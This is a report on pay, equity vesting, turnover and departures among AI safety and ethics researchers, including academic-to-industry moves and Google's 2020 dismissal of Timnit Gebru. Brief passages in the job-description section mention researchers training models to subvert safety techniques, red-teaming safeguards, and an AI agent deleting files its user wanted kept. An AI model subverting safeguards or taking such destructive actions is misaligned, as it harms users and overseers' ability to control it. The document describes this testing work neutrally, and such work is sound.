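# Keeping AI safety and ethics researchers: pay, departures and what companies lose

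## What safety and ethics teams do, how they are paid and how turnover is measured

Companies that build artificial intelligence employ people to find and reduce the harm their products may do. These people work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at older technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta. Since 2020 many of them have resigned, and employers have dismissed others or closed their teams. Some could earn far more in capabilities research, which aims to make AI models more powerful or useful, so keeping them depends partly on pay, though it is harder to say how much.

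Safety teams study and reduce dangerous or unintended behaviour in a company's AI models. Ethics teams study the social harms of AI products, such as bias, exclusion and misuse of data. Companies often call ethics work "responsible AI".

### The working week

Much of a safety researcher's week looks like ordinary machine learning work, such as writing code, training models and running experiments, but the experiments aim to make models safer. OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes turning real failures of the company's AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) into tests and training data. For example, if an agent deleted files that its user wanted to keep, a researcher would reconstruct the situation, build many variants of it, measure how often the model repeats the mistake and then train the model on those cases.

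Other tasks come before a model's release. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists writing scripts that produce test questions and documenting a new model's most worrying properties. Researchers in that job also train models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to see whether the techniques hold. Another OpenAI post, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, involves building tests with experts in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and planning red-teaming, in which staff attack their own safeguards to find weaknesses.

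An ethics team spends more of its time on products that other people build. One routine task is fairness testing, which checks whether a system works worse for some groups than for others. Companies often lack data on users' race or sex, which makes this harder. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 ethics staff from eight technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, and some of those staff had used language, region or postal code as a stand-in. Ethics teams also review planned projects. Google DeepMind's *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind* leads such reviews, runs workshops with outside experts and presents the results to an internal council. Microsoft's *Senior Program Manager, Responsible AI* belongs to a team that assesses high-impact uses of AI and advises the engineers. Other ethics work involves teaching and paperwork. Microsoft AI's *Technical Program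 Manager* works with the company's lawyers, writes training material for colleagues and checks that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, meets the company's stated principles.

The two fields draw on people with different backgrounds, though the fields overlap. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) analysed 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 responsible AI practitioners. The largest group, 24 postings, was for technical researchers working on topics from fairness to alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), and most of these employers wanted a doctorate in computer science or a related field. The next largest, 14 postings, was for researchers in policy, governance and the social side of AI, with doctorates in fields such as law, psychology, anthropology or human-computer interaction. Most of the managers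 interviewed had studied a non-technical subject such as philosophy, media studies or policy.

This matters for retention because it affects where else each person could work. OpenAI says applicants for its agent safety post need no earlier experience in safety but should be strong at machine learning, and capabilities teams want the same people. A lawyer or anthropologist on an ethics team probably has fewer other employers offering that level of pay.

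### The pay package

Pay at these companies includes a fixed salary, a bonus (often with a target set as a percentage of salary) and equity. Equity is company shares or rights to them, such as stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted. The table gives advertised pay for five posts in 2026.

| Post | Advertised pay per year | Also offered |
|---|---|---|
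| Agent safety researcher, OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| Frontier risk researcher, OpenAI | $295,000–$445,000 | Equity |
| Alignment researcher or engineer, Anthropic | $315,000–$340,000 | Equity, possibly incentive pay |
| Research strategist for ethics and safety reviews, Google DeepMind | $252,000–$275,000 | 20% bonus target, equity |
| Responsible AI programme manager, Microsoft AI, San Francisco and New York rates | $158,400–$304,200 over two grades | Further pay for some roles |

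The safety posts pay more, but they are also research and engineering jobs, while the other two are closer to management and policy. These five advertisements therefore cannot show whether the higher pay is for working on safety or for technical skills. OpenAI and Anthropic also promise equity, which may be the largest part of the pay, but their advertisements do not state its value.

That equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's property, over several years, and people who resign early typically lose whatever has not yet vested. Even vested shares may be hard to sell while a company is private. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq, there had been no public market for them until then. A private company can hold a tender offer, an organised chance for staff to sell shares before a listing. Bloomberg Law's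 *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan for one that would let some Anthropic employees sell part of their holdings.

An invented example shows how this can discourage people from leaving at first and later make it easier. A researcher joins a private company on a salary of $350,000, with shares worth $1.2 million that vest in four equal yearly parts. After one year she owns $300,000 of shares and would forfeit $900,000 by leaving, so a rival has to offer that much extra to match her pay. During the second year the share price triples. By the end of that year she owns shares worth $1.8 million and would forfeit another $1.8 million, twice as much as a year earlier. If the price holds, by the end of the fourth year she owns $3.6 million and would forfeit nothing. Once a tender offer or a listing lets her sell, she can afford to join a university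 or a charity, or to stop working for a while. The higher share price, which made leaving more expensive in the second year, now makes it easier, unless the company has given her a new grant in the meantime.

Economists have found this pattern in other workforces. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, studied companies that gave stock options to employees well below the top. Staff turnover fell by about two percentage points a year while the options were vesting, but only where share prices had done well since the grant. In the following year 87% of the fall reversed, so they concluded that the options delay departures rather than prevent them. Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used data on individual employees and found that the quitting rate of option holders rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after a vesting date.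 They estimated that the options delayed departures by three to five months.

The effect can be much larger at the top of a company. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied a change in regulation that prompted 723 firms to drop the vesting periods on their options. Chief executives could then keep 33% more of their options when they left, and their rate of voluntary departure rose from 5% to 21%. Because the rule reached each firm on a nearly random date, this is good evidence that vesting itself had kept executives from leaving. None of these studies is about AI researchers, whose grants may be far larger relative to salary and whose reasons for staying may have less to do with money.

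### The condition for staying

Economists call the best job that a worker could take instead of the present one the outside option. They also have a name for the pay that a worker gives up for a job with attractive features, or demands for one with unpleasant features: the compensating differential. Together these give a simple condition. A person stays as long as

present pay + value placed on the present work ≥ best rival offer + value placed on the rival's work.

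All four terms are in money per year, and present pay includes the equity that will vest if the person stays. For example, a safety researcher might earn $700,000 in total and have an offer of $1 million to do capabilities research elsewhere. If she values the safety work at $400,000 a year more than the other job, she stays, and her compensating differential is the $300,000 she gives up. The rival would have to offer more than $1.1 million to move her. A few people may get offers well above that because of the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay.

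Suppose her employer then cancels her main project, and the extra value she places on the work drops to $200,000. She leaves, although neither her pay nor the rival's offer has changed. A company can therefore lose a safety researcher because a rival offers more or because she values her work there less, and a counter-offer directly addresses only the first cause.

A weakness of the condition is that nobody can observe the value a person places on work, so one can explain any decision afterwards by picking a suitable number. The condition is more useful when pay and work change at different times, because one can then check which change the departures followed. Vested shares appear on neither side of the condition, since the researcher keeps them whether she stays or leaves. But someone who already has $3.6 million may well place more value on work she believes in and less on the next pay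 rise.

### Three measures of turnover

Reports on AI companies use several measures of turnover. The retention rate is the share of people hired in a given period who still work at the company after a stated time. If a company hires 100 people in one year and 81 of them still work there two years later, its two-year retention rate is 81%. The exit rate is the share of staff who leave in a year. The arrivals-to-departures ratio is the number of people hired divided by the number who left over the same period.

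That last ratio reflects growth as much as loyalty. A company that hires 400 people and loses 100 has a ratio of 4, whether those 100 were a fifth of a staff of 500 or a twentieth of a staff of 2,000.

A two-year retention rate R converts to a yearly exit rate on the assumption that the same fraction of people, e, leaves each year. After one year 1 − e of the group remains and after two years (1 − e)², which must equal R. Hence

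e = 1 − √R.

If the two-year retention rate R is 0.81, its square root is 0.9, so the yearly exit rate is 10%. Halving the two-year loss of 19% gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut is inaccurate when losses are heavy. If R is 0.36, it gives 32% a year, while the true figure is 40%. The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful where equity vests on fixed dates, because Gong and colleagues found that quitting jumped just after those dates.

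Even with good retention, a team of ten will probably lose someone within two years. If each member has an 81% chance of staying that long and decides independently of the others, the chance that all ten stay is 0.81^10, or about 12%. On average, the team would lose about two members, and the chance of losing half or more is under 3%.

In a close team, though, people do not decide independently. They often share a manager, a vesting date and the same complaints. When a respected leader goes, the work is worth less to those who remain, and the leader can tell the new employer whom to recruit. These ties make it more likely that everyone stays or everyone leaves. If all ten people always stayed or left together, at the same average rate, the team would have an 81% chance of keeping everyone and a 19% chance of losing everyone. If they decided independently, the chance of losing all ten would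 be about one in 16 million. Even an accurate company-wide retention rate does not show whether the members of a ten-person safety team are likely to leave independently or together.

### Exit, voice and four kinds of loss

People who dislike what their employer is doing can also stay and object. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting from within "voice". He argued that objections carry more weight when the person making them could credibly leave. He also argued that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and would have objected most forcefully, tend to leave first.

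Ethics teams spend most of their time raising concerns, often with little power to get them acted on. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," one former team member told Ahlawat and colleagues; the team had to search the company for products to work on. Staff in that study got changes made by presenting them as preparation for regulation or as quality control, and had far less success with concerns that fitted neither. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that companies had made it more routine since about 2023, with dedicated posts and regular fairness tests, but more than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave it lower priority than other AI development.

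Being overruled again and again wears people down. An interviewee in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said of ethics that "it always takes a back seat to delivery", and others described exhaustion after managers had repeatedly dismissed their concerns as impractical or unprofitable. In terms of the condition for staying, raising concerns without effect lowers the value of the present work. Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how often this leads to resignation.

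A count of departures should separate four events that news reports often conflate: resignations, dismissals, team closures and transfers. In a resignation, the employee decides to leave. In a dismissal, which here includes redundancy, the company decides, and the employee may have wanted to stay. A team closure ends the unit and its remit, whatever happens to its members. A transfer moves someone to other work within the same company, so it does not change the retention rate.

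In a hypothetical safety team of ten, three members resign and the company dismisses one. It then closes the team, moves four people to product development and lets the last two continue their safety research in another department. The personnel records show four departures, but eight of the ten people no longer work on safety at the company.

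## Universities losing AI researchers to companies

Companies were hiring AI researchers away from universities well before they had safety teams. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, sold a start-up to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students. Economists have since tracked tens of thousands of researchers, and the data on moves from universities to companies are better than for any other movement of AI researchers between employers. They give a first idea of how much pay matters to these researchers and what happens to their work after they leave.

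### Pay and the rate of leaving

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to US Census Bureau job records to track the employers and quarterly earnings of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Most earlier studies relied on surveys or on the employers named in papers, so they lost track of people who stopped publishing. The paper defines an AI researcher as anyone who had published more in AI, or a neighbouring field such as computer vision, than in any other field. "Industry" means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and charities.

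The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Universities also gained researchers, but more slowly. The number of AI researchers in the academic records rose from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500.

The pay gap between industry and academia widened mainly among the best-paid researchers. The threshold for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In academia, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Top industry pay therefore went from about twice the academic figure to about five times. The true gap is probably larger, because the records include vested shares and exercised options but leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the share price.

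For most people the difference was much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021 the average man earned $158,000 in the industry group and $93,000 in academia, while the average woman earned $113,000 and $77,000. The superstar effect would produce this pattern, with a fivefold gap at the top and less than a twofold gap on average. The pattern also seems particular to AI, since the top-1% gap grew by 400% for AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, compared with 75% for scientists as a whole.

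As pay in industry rose, the share of academic AI researchers moving there each year grew from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by the early 2020s. Nearly all of this movement was among researchers under 40, whose yearly rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. The rate for older researchers rose only from 0.8% to 1.1%. If the 6.6% rate held steady, half of a group of young researchers would leave for industry within ten years.

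After 2017, the annual rate at which young researchers moved to large, long-established companies (those with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect the change with the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that worked better with more data and computing power. Part of the rise may instead reflect Google's age. The company was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in 2018, which could have moved it into the long-established category. That cannot explain the whole rise, because moves to other firms would then have fallen.

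While companies were raising pay, they were also building much larger computing systems than universities could afford, which made the work they offered more valuable. Because both changes happened in the same years, these records cannot separate the effect of pay on researchers' departures from the effect of the work.

Some researchers took industry money while keeping their university posts. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both are undercounts because the payroll records omit most consulting income. A university that allows second jobs may keep someone it would otherwise lose, though it gives up part of that person's time.

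### How companies pick out researchers

Many of the people universities lose have never held a permanent academic post. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used job histories from online professional profiles to follow 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. Among those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 26% held tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, three years later. Another 5% worked at one of six large technology firms: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who finished in 2020, 15% were on the tenure track three years later and 11% were at the six firms. The shift was, if anything, slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 top-ranked departments.

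Publishing AI research seems to help people get these company jobs. Each AI paper a researcher published before graduating was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of a first job at one of the six firms, an increase of about 7% over the average chance. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs instead. These are only correlations. People who already want to work at Google may choose to write AI papers, and more capable people may both publish more and get more offers.

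Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether publication itself makes a difference by looking at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes public both the papers it accepts and those it rejects. Three or four referees score each submission, with 6 meaning a marginal acceptance, and an editor then decides. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those scores, the decision depends a good deal on which editor handles the paper. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 by having different editors handle the same papers, and 60% of the papers that one editor accepted were rejected by the other.

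This kind of luck helps economists estimate how publication affects careers. If two people with similar records submit papers of similar quality and only one gets in, a later difference in their careers probably comes from the publication. But most rejected papers are not similar to accepted ones. The study covered nearly 18,000 people who submitted for the first time between 2017 and 2020 and did not work at one of the six firms the year before. The referees' most common score averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected ones.

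The solution was to count some rejected authors more heavily than others. From a person's referee scores, age, education, earlier jobs and earlier publications, one can estimate the probability p that the paper would get in. Each rejected author then receives a weight of

p / (1 − p).

A rejected author with a 75% chance of acceptance therefore gets a weight of 3, and one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25. Miserocchi and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the weighted rejected group matched the accepted group's average on each of these characteristics. They then measured how much the share of each group working at the six firms rose after the conference, and subtracted the rejected group's rise from the accepted group's. This removes any rise that would have happened anyway, such as from a general hiring boom.

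With these weights, an accepted paper raised the chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), reaching 9.4 points by the third year. It was about 2 points for established academics.

Most of this gain went to men. Among women who were students or postdocs, acceptance had no lasting effect on hiring by the six firms but raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 percentage points in the following two years. This fits the Census data, in which women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

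The comparison is good but not perfect. Even after weighting, accepted papers scored 0.4 points higher on average, and editors may have noticed merits that the scores missed, so part of the effect could reflect better research. The study also treats a paper's authors, about five on average, as separate cases even though they share a single decision, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Still, the result holds under several methods, including one that paired 1,263 accepted authors with 1,263 similar rejected ones. A public success appears to improve a researcher's alternatives to their current job within about a year, most of all for those who do not yet have a permanent university job.

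### Publishing after the move

Researchers whom companies notice through their papers publish fewer papers after moving to industry. Akcigit and colleagues measured this by comparing academics who left for industry with academics who moved to another university. They left out academics who stayed put because people who change jobs may differ from those who don't. Each comparison matched people of the same age, in the same field and year, and the moves took place between 2004 and 2018.

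Three years after the move, AI researchers who had gone to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than if they had followed the same path as those who changed university. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year, which started at 65%, was 30 percentage points lower. They also earned 63% more than the comparison group, while scientists in all fields who made the same move earned 23% more.

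Patents, by contrast, rose by 530%, though from a very low base. Before the move, these researchers averaged 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year. On those averages, a researcher published about 1.4 fewer papers a year after moving and gained about a third of a patent. The patent estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 18 times the earlier rate. The estimate for the fall in papers is much more precise, ranging from 57% to 71%.

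Miserocchi and colleagues found a somewhat smaller fall. Five years after joining one of the six firms, researchers published 57% fewer conference papers than people who had taken tenure-track posts. They published 46% fewer AI papers and about 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | US academics taking jobs outside universities | Researchers worldwide joining one of six firms |
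| Comparison group | Academics moving between universities | Researchers taking tenure-track posts |
| Papers counted | All papers in a general research database | Papers at 89 computer science conferences |
| Average before the move | 2.1 papers a year | 0.5 papers a year |
| Time after the move | Three years | Five years |
| Fall in all papers counted | 65% | 57% |

Several of these differences could explain the gap. The six firms run large research laboratories that published many papers in those years, whereas the Census category of industry includes many employers with no interest in publishing. Company researchers also meet and recruit one another at conferences, so people who move to a company may keep submitting to conferences and give up journal articles first. Only the general database would fully reflect the drop in journal articles.

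The two studies also calculate changes in output differently, so the same data can give very different percentages. Suppose a researcher goes from two papers a year to one after joining a company, while a colleague who changed university goes from three to four. Akcigit and colleagues compare proportional changes. The company researcher's output halved while the colleague's rose by a third, and 0.5 divided by 4/3 is 0.375, a relative fall of 62.5%. Miserocchi and colleagues compare changes in the number of papers. The company researcher lost one paper and the colleague gained one, a difference of two papers, which is 100% of the company researcher's original output.

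The difference between the 57% and 65% estimates probably has little to do with the periods studied. Miserocchi and colleagues required five years of data on either side of a move, and their records end in 2023, so the latest moves they could include took place in 2018, as in the Census study. Chance may explain more of the difference, since the margin of error for the 57% estimate runs from about 49% to 64% and overlaps with the range for the 65% estimate. Both studies suggest that researchers who leave for industry publish less than half as much as they otherwise would.

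Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public is missing about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 in other areas of computer science, because researchers chose the six firms over academic posts. They advise treating the count with caution. If researchers publish unusually large amounts to attract a company's offer, their output would have dropped anyway and the count is too high. But future company researchers' output was already rising faster than the comparison group's, and if that would have continued, the count is too low. Another difficulty is that universities have a limited number of posts, and when one researcher turns a post down, another usually takes it and writes papers too.

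Researchers who publish less after joining a company do not necessarily lose influence. Those who joined the six firms became about 11 percentage points less likely in a given year to produce any work that others cited within three years. But their chance of producing work in the most-cited tenth rose by 0.4 percentage points in AI, from 0.8%, while it fell in other areas of computer science.

### The students left behind

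Professors also teach, so losing them may affect what their students can do years later. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, looked for this effect in the companies that students went on to found. In the article's 2022 manuscript, they counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities wholly or partly between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. They matched these departures with 504 founders of AI companies who had graduated from affected and unaffected universities.

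Where departures of tenured professors were higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), nearly 5% fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later founded AI companies. Those who did raised about 20%, or $1.66 million, less in early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, and neither did departures of untenured staff. Gofman and Jin take this as a sign that the students missed out on knowledge, since students lose more of a professor's teaching when the professor leaves before they arrive than when the professor leaves halfway through their studies.

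They tested several other explanations. The affected universities attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships as before, so the best doctoral students had probably not gone elsewhere. A weaker local economy is an unlikely cause, because 87% of the founders set up in a different city from their university. Graduates of the affected universities also founded as many other information technology companies as before, which suggests that the universities as a whole were not in decline. This last test would miss a department that was getting worse only in AI, a decline that might well lead professors to leave. The timing of the effect still favours the knowledge explanation, but with about 500 founders the evidence is not overwhelming.

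Start-ups are a narrow measure of what students learn, but the mechanism should apply more widely. It may matter more in a small speciality, where one professor trains a large share of the next generation.

### Moves back to universities

Researchers also move from companies to universities. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used publication records to measure moves in both directions. They found that more researchers moved to industry than to universities, though some went back. They did not track those who went back as a separate group, so it is unclear whether returning researchers resume publishing at their old rate.

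Miserocchi and colleagues report that in a typical year between 2000 and 2023, 5.9% of the academics in their data moved to industry, while 0.6% of people at the six firms and 1.7% of those at other companies moved to academia. Applying these rates to the size of each group gives a rough estimate of about 28,000 moves from academia to industry and 12,000 the other way. Some of the people who moved to academia had never worked at a university before.

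People who have recently left a university seem more likely to go back than industry researchers in general. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who left academia stayed in industry over the next five years. Assuming a steady yearly rate, as with the retention rates earlier, nearly 7% left industry each year (1 − 0.7^(1/5)). Most of them presumably returned to a university, though some may have moved abroad and dropped out of the American records.

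Many people return to academia, but Akcigit and colleagues counted only those who stayed out for at least four calendar years. Their 65% figure for publishing therefore excludes anyone who tried a company for two years, missed publishing and went back. The average effect of taking a company job on publishing is probably smaller when short stays are included.

### Public knowledge and company resources

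Many academics think the drain harms the public. In their *Nature* essay *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that universities do research out of curiosity and can criticise a technology without a stake in selling it, and that both functions suffer when companies hire the most promising people. Akcigit and colleagues add that universities replicate and evaluate other people's results, and are well placed to do long-term work on the robustness, alignment and safety of AI, which commercial employers may neglect. Miserocchi and colleagues make a similar point about the steep falls they found in public research on computer security, robotics and software testing. For example, nobody could independently check whether a surgical robot is safe if everyone able to do so worked for its makers.

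*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki and three co-authors, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, the study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. Young and highly cited researchers were the most likely to move. Schneier and Sanders quote the study's finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move within a year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. That figure compares people who differ in both experience and citations, so it exaggerates the effect of either one alone.

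One argument for these moves is that companies let researchers do things that universities cannot. Gofman and Jin list pay, computing power, large datasets and the chance to bring an idea to many users among the reasons professors leave. Färber and Tampakis, in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), found that company papers consistently had more impact than university papers over the previous decade. Google developed the transformer and published it for anyone to use. Miserocchi and colleagues found that AI research on language, which needs a great deal of computing power, fell less after a move than other AI research did.

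The findings on influence seem to conflict because they measure different things. Färber and Tampakis compared papers, so their results may also reflect companies hiring people who were already highly cited and choosing which results to release. Studies that follow the same person before and after a move are better evidence of its effect. A 2021 study of this kind by Jurowetzki and colleagues found that citations rose at first, but the gain faded over about ten years. Better resources would explain the early rise, while the later decline suggests that the advantage does not last, at least in published work.

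Unpublished work is harder to judge, because a researcher who stops publishing may be improving a product that millions of people use or may be doing very little. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian have argued that large companies sometimes hire top researchers mainly to keep them from rivals, though the International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* treats this argument with some suspicion. If they are right, the public sometimes loses the papers without getting better products. The disagreement depends largely on what the same people would have achieved at a university with far less computing power, and comparing researchers who changed jobs can't settle that.

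Schneier and Sanders advise universities not to compete on pay to keep researchers. They would raise pay for students and postdocs, limit it for star professors, and offer intellectual freedom and public purpose instead. They cite evidence that people accept salaries about 20% lower for industry research jobs that allow publication than for those that forbid it. This gap, known as a compensating differential, gives a rough idea of how much pay researchers might give up for the freedom and purpose universities offer.

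For most AI researchers, the freedom to publish could make up for much of the pay gap between universities and companies. Between 2011 and 2021, average academic pay was about 41% below industry pay for men and 32% below for women, so accepting 20% less pay in return for that freedom would cover about half of the gap or more. Tenure and a free choice of topic might cover much of the rest. At the threshold of the top 1%, however, academic pay was 80% lower. Few people are likely to accept a cut that large for the freedom to publish, so a university trying to keep its most sought-after researchers would need another way to close the gap, such as shared appointments with companies.

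### Safety and ethics researchers in these data

None of these studies reports separate results for safety or ethics researchers. Akcigit and colleagues sorted people by broad field, such as machine learning or computer vision, which does not separate machine learning specialists who work on safety from those who work on advertising. The Census data may also leave out many ethics researchers, because it does not count people who publish mostly in law, anthropology or psychology as AI researchers.

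The category closest to AI safety and ethics is what Miserocchi and colleagues call security, privacy and society. Researchers published 87% less in it after moving to one of the six firms, the largest proportional drop in any category. But it covers computer security, human-computer interaction, computational biology, visualisation and the overlap of economics with computing, and it started from only four papers a year for every hundred researchers. Publishing on bias or alignment could have changed quite differently. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that companies produce too little work on bias and fairness because it does more for the public than for profits, but they leave testing this to future research.

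The employers are also a poor match. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are not among the six firms and are too young to count as long-established companies. The Census records end in 2021. The publishing estimates use only moves made by 2018, before the bidding of 2025 and 2026 and before Google DeepMind tightened its limits on what researchers may publish.

Some of these findings probably apply to safety researchers better than others. A safety researcher with a doctorate in machine learning and a paper at ICLR has the same qualifications as the people in these studies, and presumably receives similar offers. The fall in publishing is a less reliable guide to what happens with safety research. A company may be glad to publish a method that makes every firm's models safer, since it would lose few sales by doing so, but reluctant to publish evidence that its own model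 is dangerous. Both kinds of paper are too rare to affect an average across all AI research.

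## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2021

In 2020, Google and one of its researchers fell out over her right to publish. Within three months, the company lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team, which had about a dozen people studying the social harms of AI. Leaked emails and interviews with staff make the case unusually easy to follow.

### What the team did

Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, left Microsoft for Google in 2016 to work on bias in AI. The team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked her to manage them. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, credited Mitchell's persistence rather than generosity from Google, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

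Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. Earlier that year she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had shown that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph was nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru had doubts about Google because friends there had told her of harassment and discrimination, and she thought the job level it offered was too low for her experience. She joined anyway for the chance to run the team with Mitchell.

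The team mainly did research and had more independence than Google's other responsible AI groups, which worked more closely with the business. Mitchell also wanted to change products. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes several successes. After the team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies assumed an engineer was a "he", one member spoke privately to an engineer on the product, and Gmail's suggestions eventually stopped using gendered pronouns. The team also introduced model cards, short documents describing where an AI model works well and where it is likely to fail, and Google's cloud division adopted them. On facial recognition, the team helped persuade Google to offer only a limited service that identified public figures for vetted media customers, although Amazon and Microsoft sold more general ones.

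Google also benefited from being able to cite the team's work in public. In October 2019 a reporter asked Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, whether the company's new language model, BERT, would pick up sexist language. Dean replied that Google checked for this and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. People would find that answer reassuring only if they believed Mitchell and Gebru would speak up about a problem.

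They had a harder time inside the company. Product teams often had no engineers to spare for ethics work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. In late 2018 she and Gebru complained to Dean about the treatment of women in his division. In 2020 Gebru planned to study whether technology from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well, but questions from lawyers and Waymo staff delayed the study for months. Publishing was a perk of the job, but it was also one of the team's ways of getting things changed. Gebru told Bloomberg that when persuasion inside Google failed, the team sometimes published a paper so that outside attention would bring the issue back into the company.

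### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Nobody had invited their team. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they began writing a paper on the risks of these models. The paper eventually had seven authors, five of them from Google.

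The draft described four risks, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Training large language models uses a great deal of energy and money. Their training data are too big for anyone to check, so they include racist and sexist language, and they underrepresent people who write little online. Building ever larger models also draws research away from other approaches. Finally, the models' fluent text can mislead readers, for example when someone uses it to spread misinformation. The draft contained no new experiments, and one academic who read it called it "middle of the road". But Google was already using BERT, one of its own large language models, in its search engine.

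In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, told Gebru to withdraw the paper, already submitted to a conference, or remove the Google authors' names. On Thanksgiving Day Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections from a document he was not allowed to give her. She sent Kacholia a six-page reply. On 1 December she offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open review process. She said she would otherwise leave after she had time to prepare her team. In a separate email to a list for women at Google Brain, her team's AI laboratory, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

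Kacholia replied the next day that Google would not meet the conditions and that Gebru's employment would end immediately. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes Gebru's email to colleagues and Dean's email giving Google's side. Dean wrote that Google accepted "her decision to resign", but Gebru says Google fired her.

On balance, Gebru's exit looks more like a dismissal than a resignation, though neither word fits perfectly. She offered to resign conditionally and at a later date, but Google chose the actual date. Kacholia also wrote that parts of Gebru's email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", which is a reason to dismiss someone rather than to accept a resignation.

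The two sides also disagree about the paper. Dean said the authors had shared it one day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before writing began. Several Google researchers told Bloomberg that the company enforced the two-week rule unevenly. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had never checked the quality of the literature review in his papers.

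Dean's scientific complaint had some substance. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when better figures existed. The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one model. That estimate covers a method that searches through many possible designs, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary training run. The paper puts a single training run of BERT at roughly the energy of a flight across America. Authors usually fix a problem like this by revising the paper, and the conference's reviewers accepted this one.

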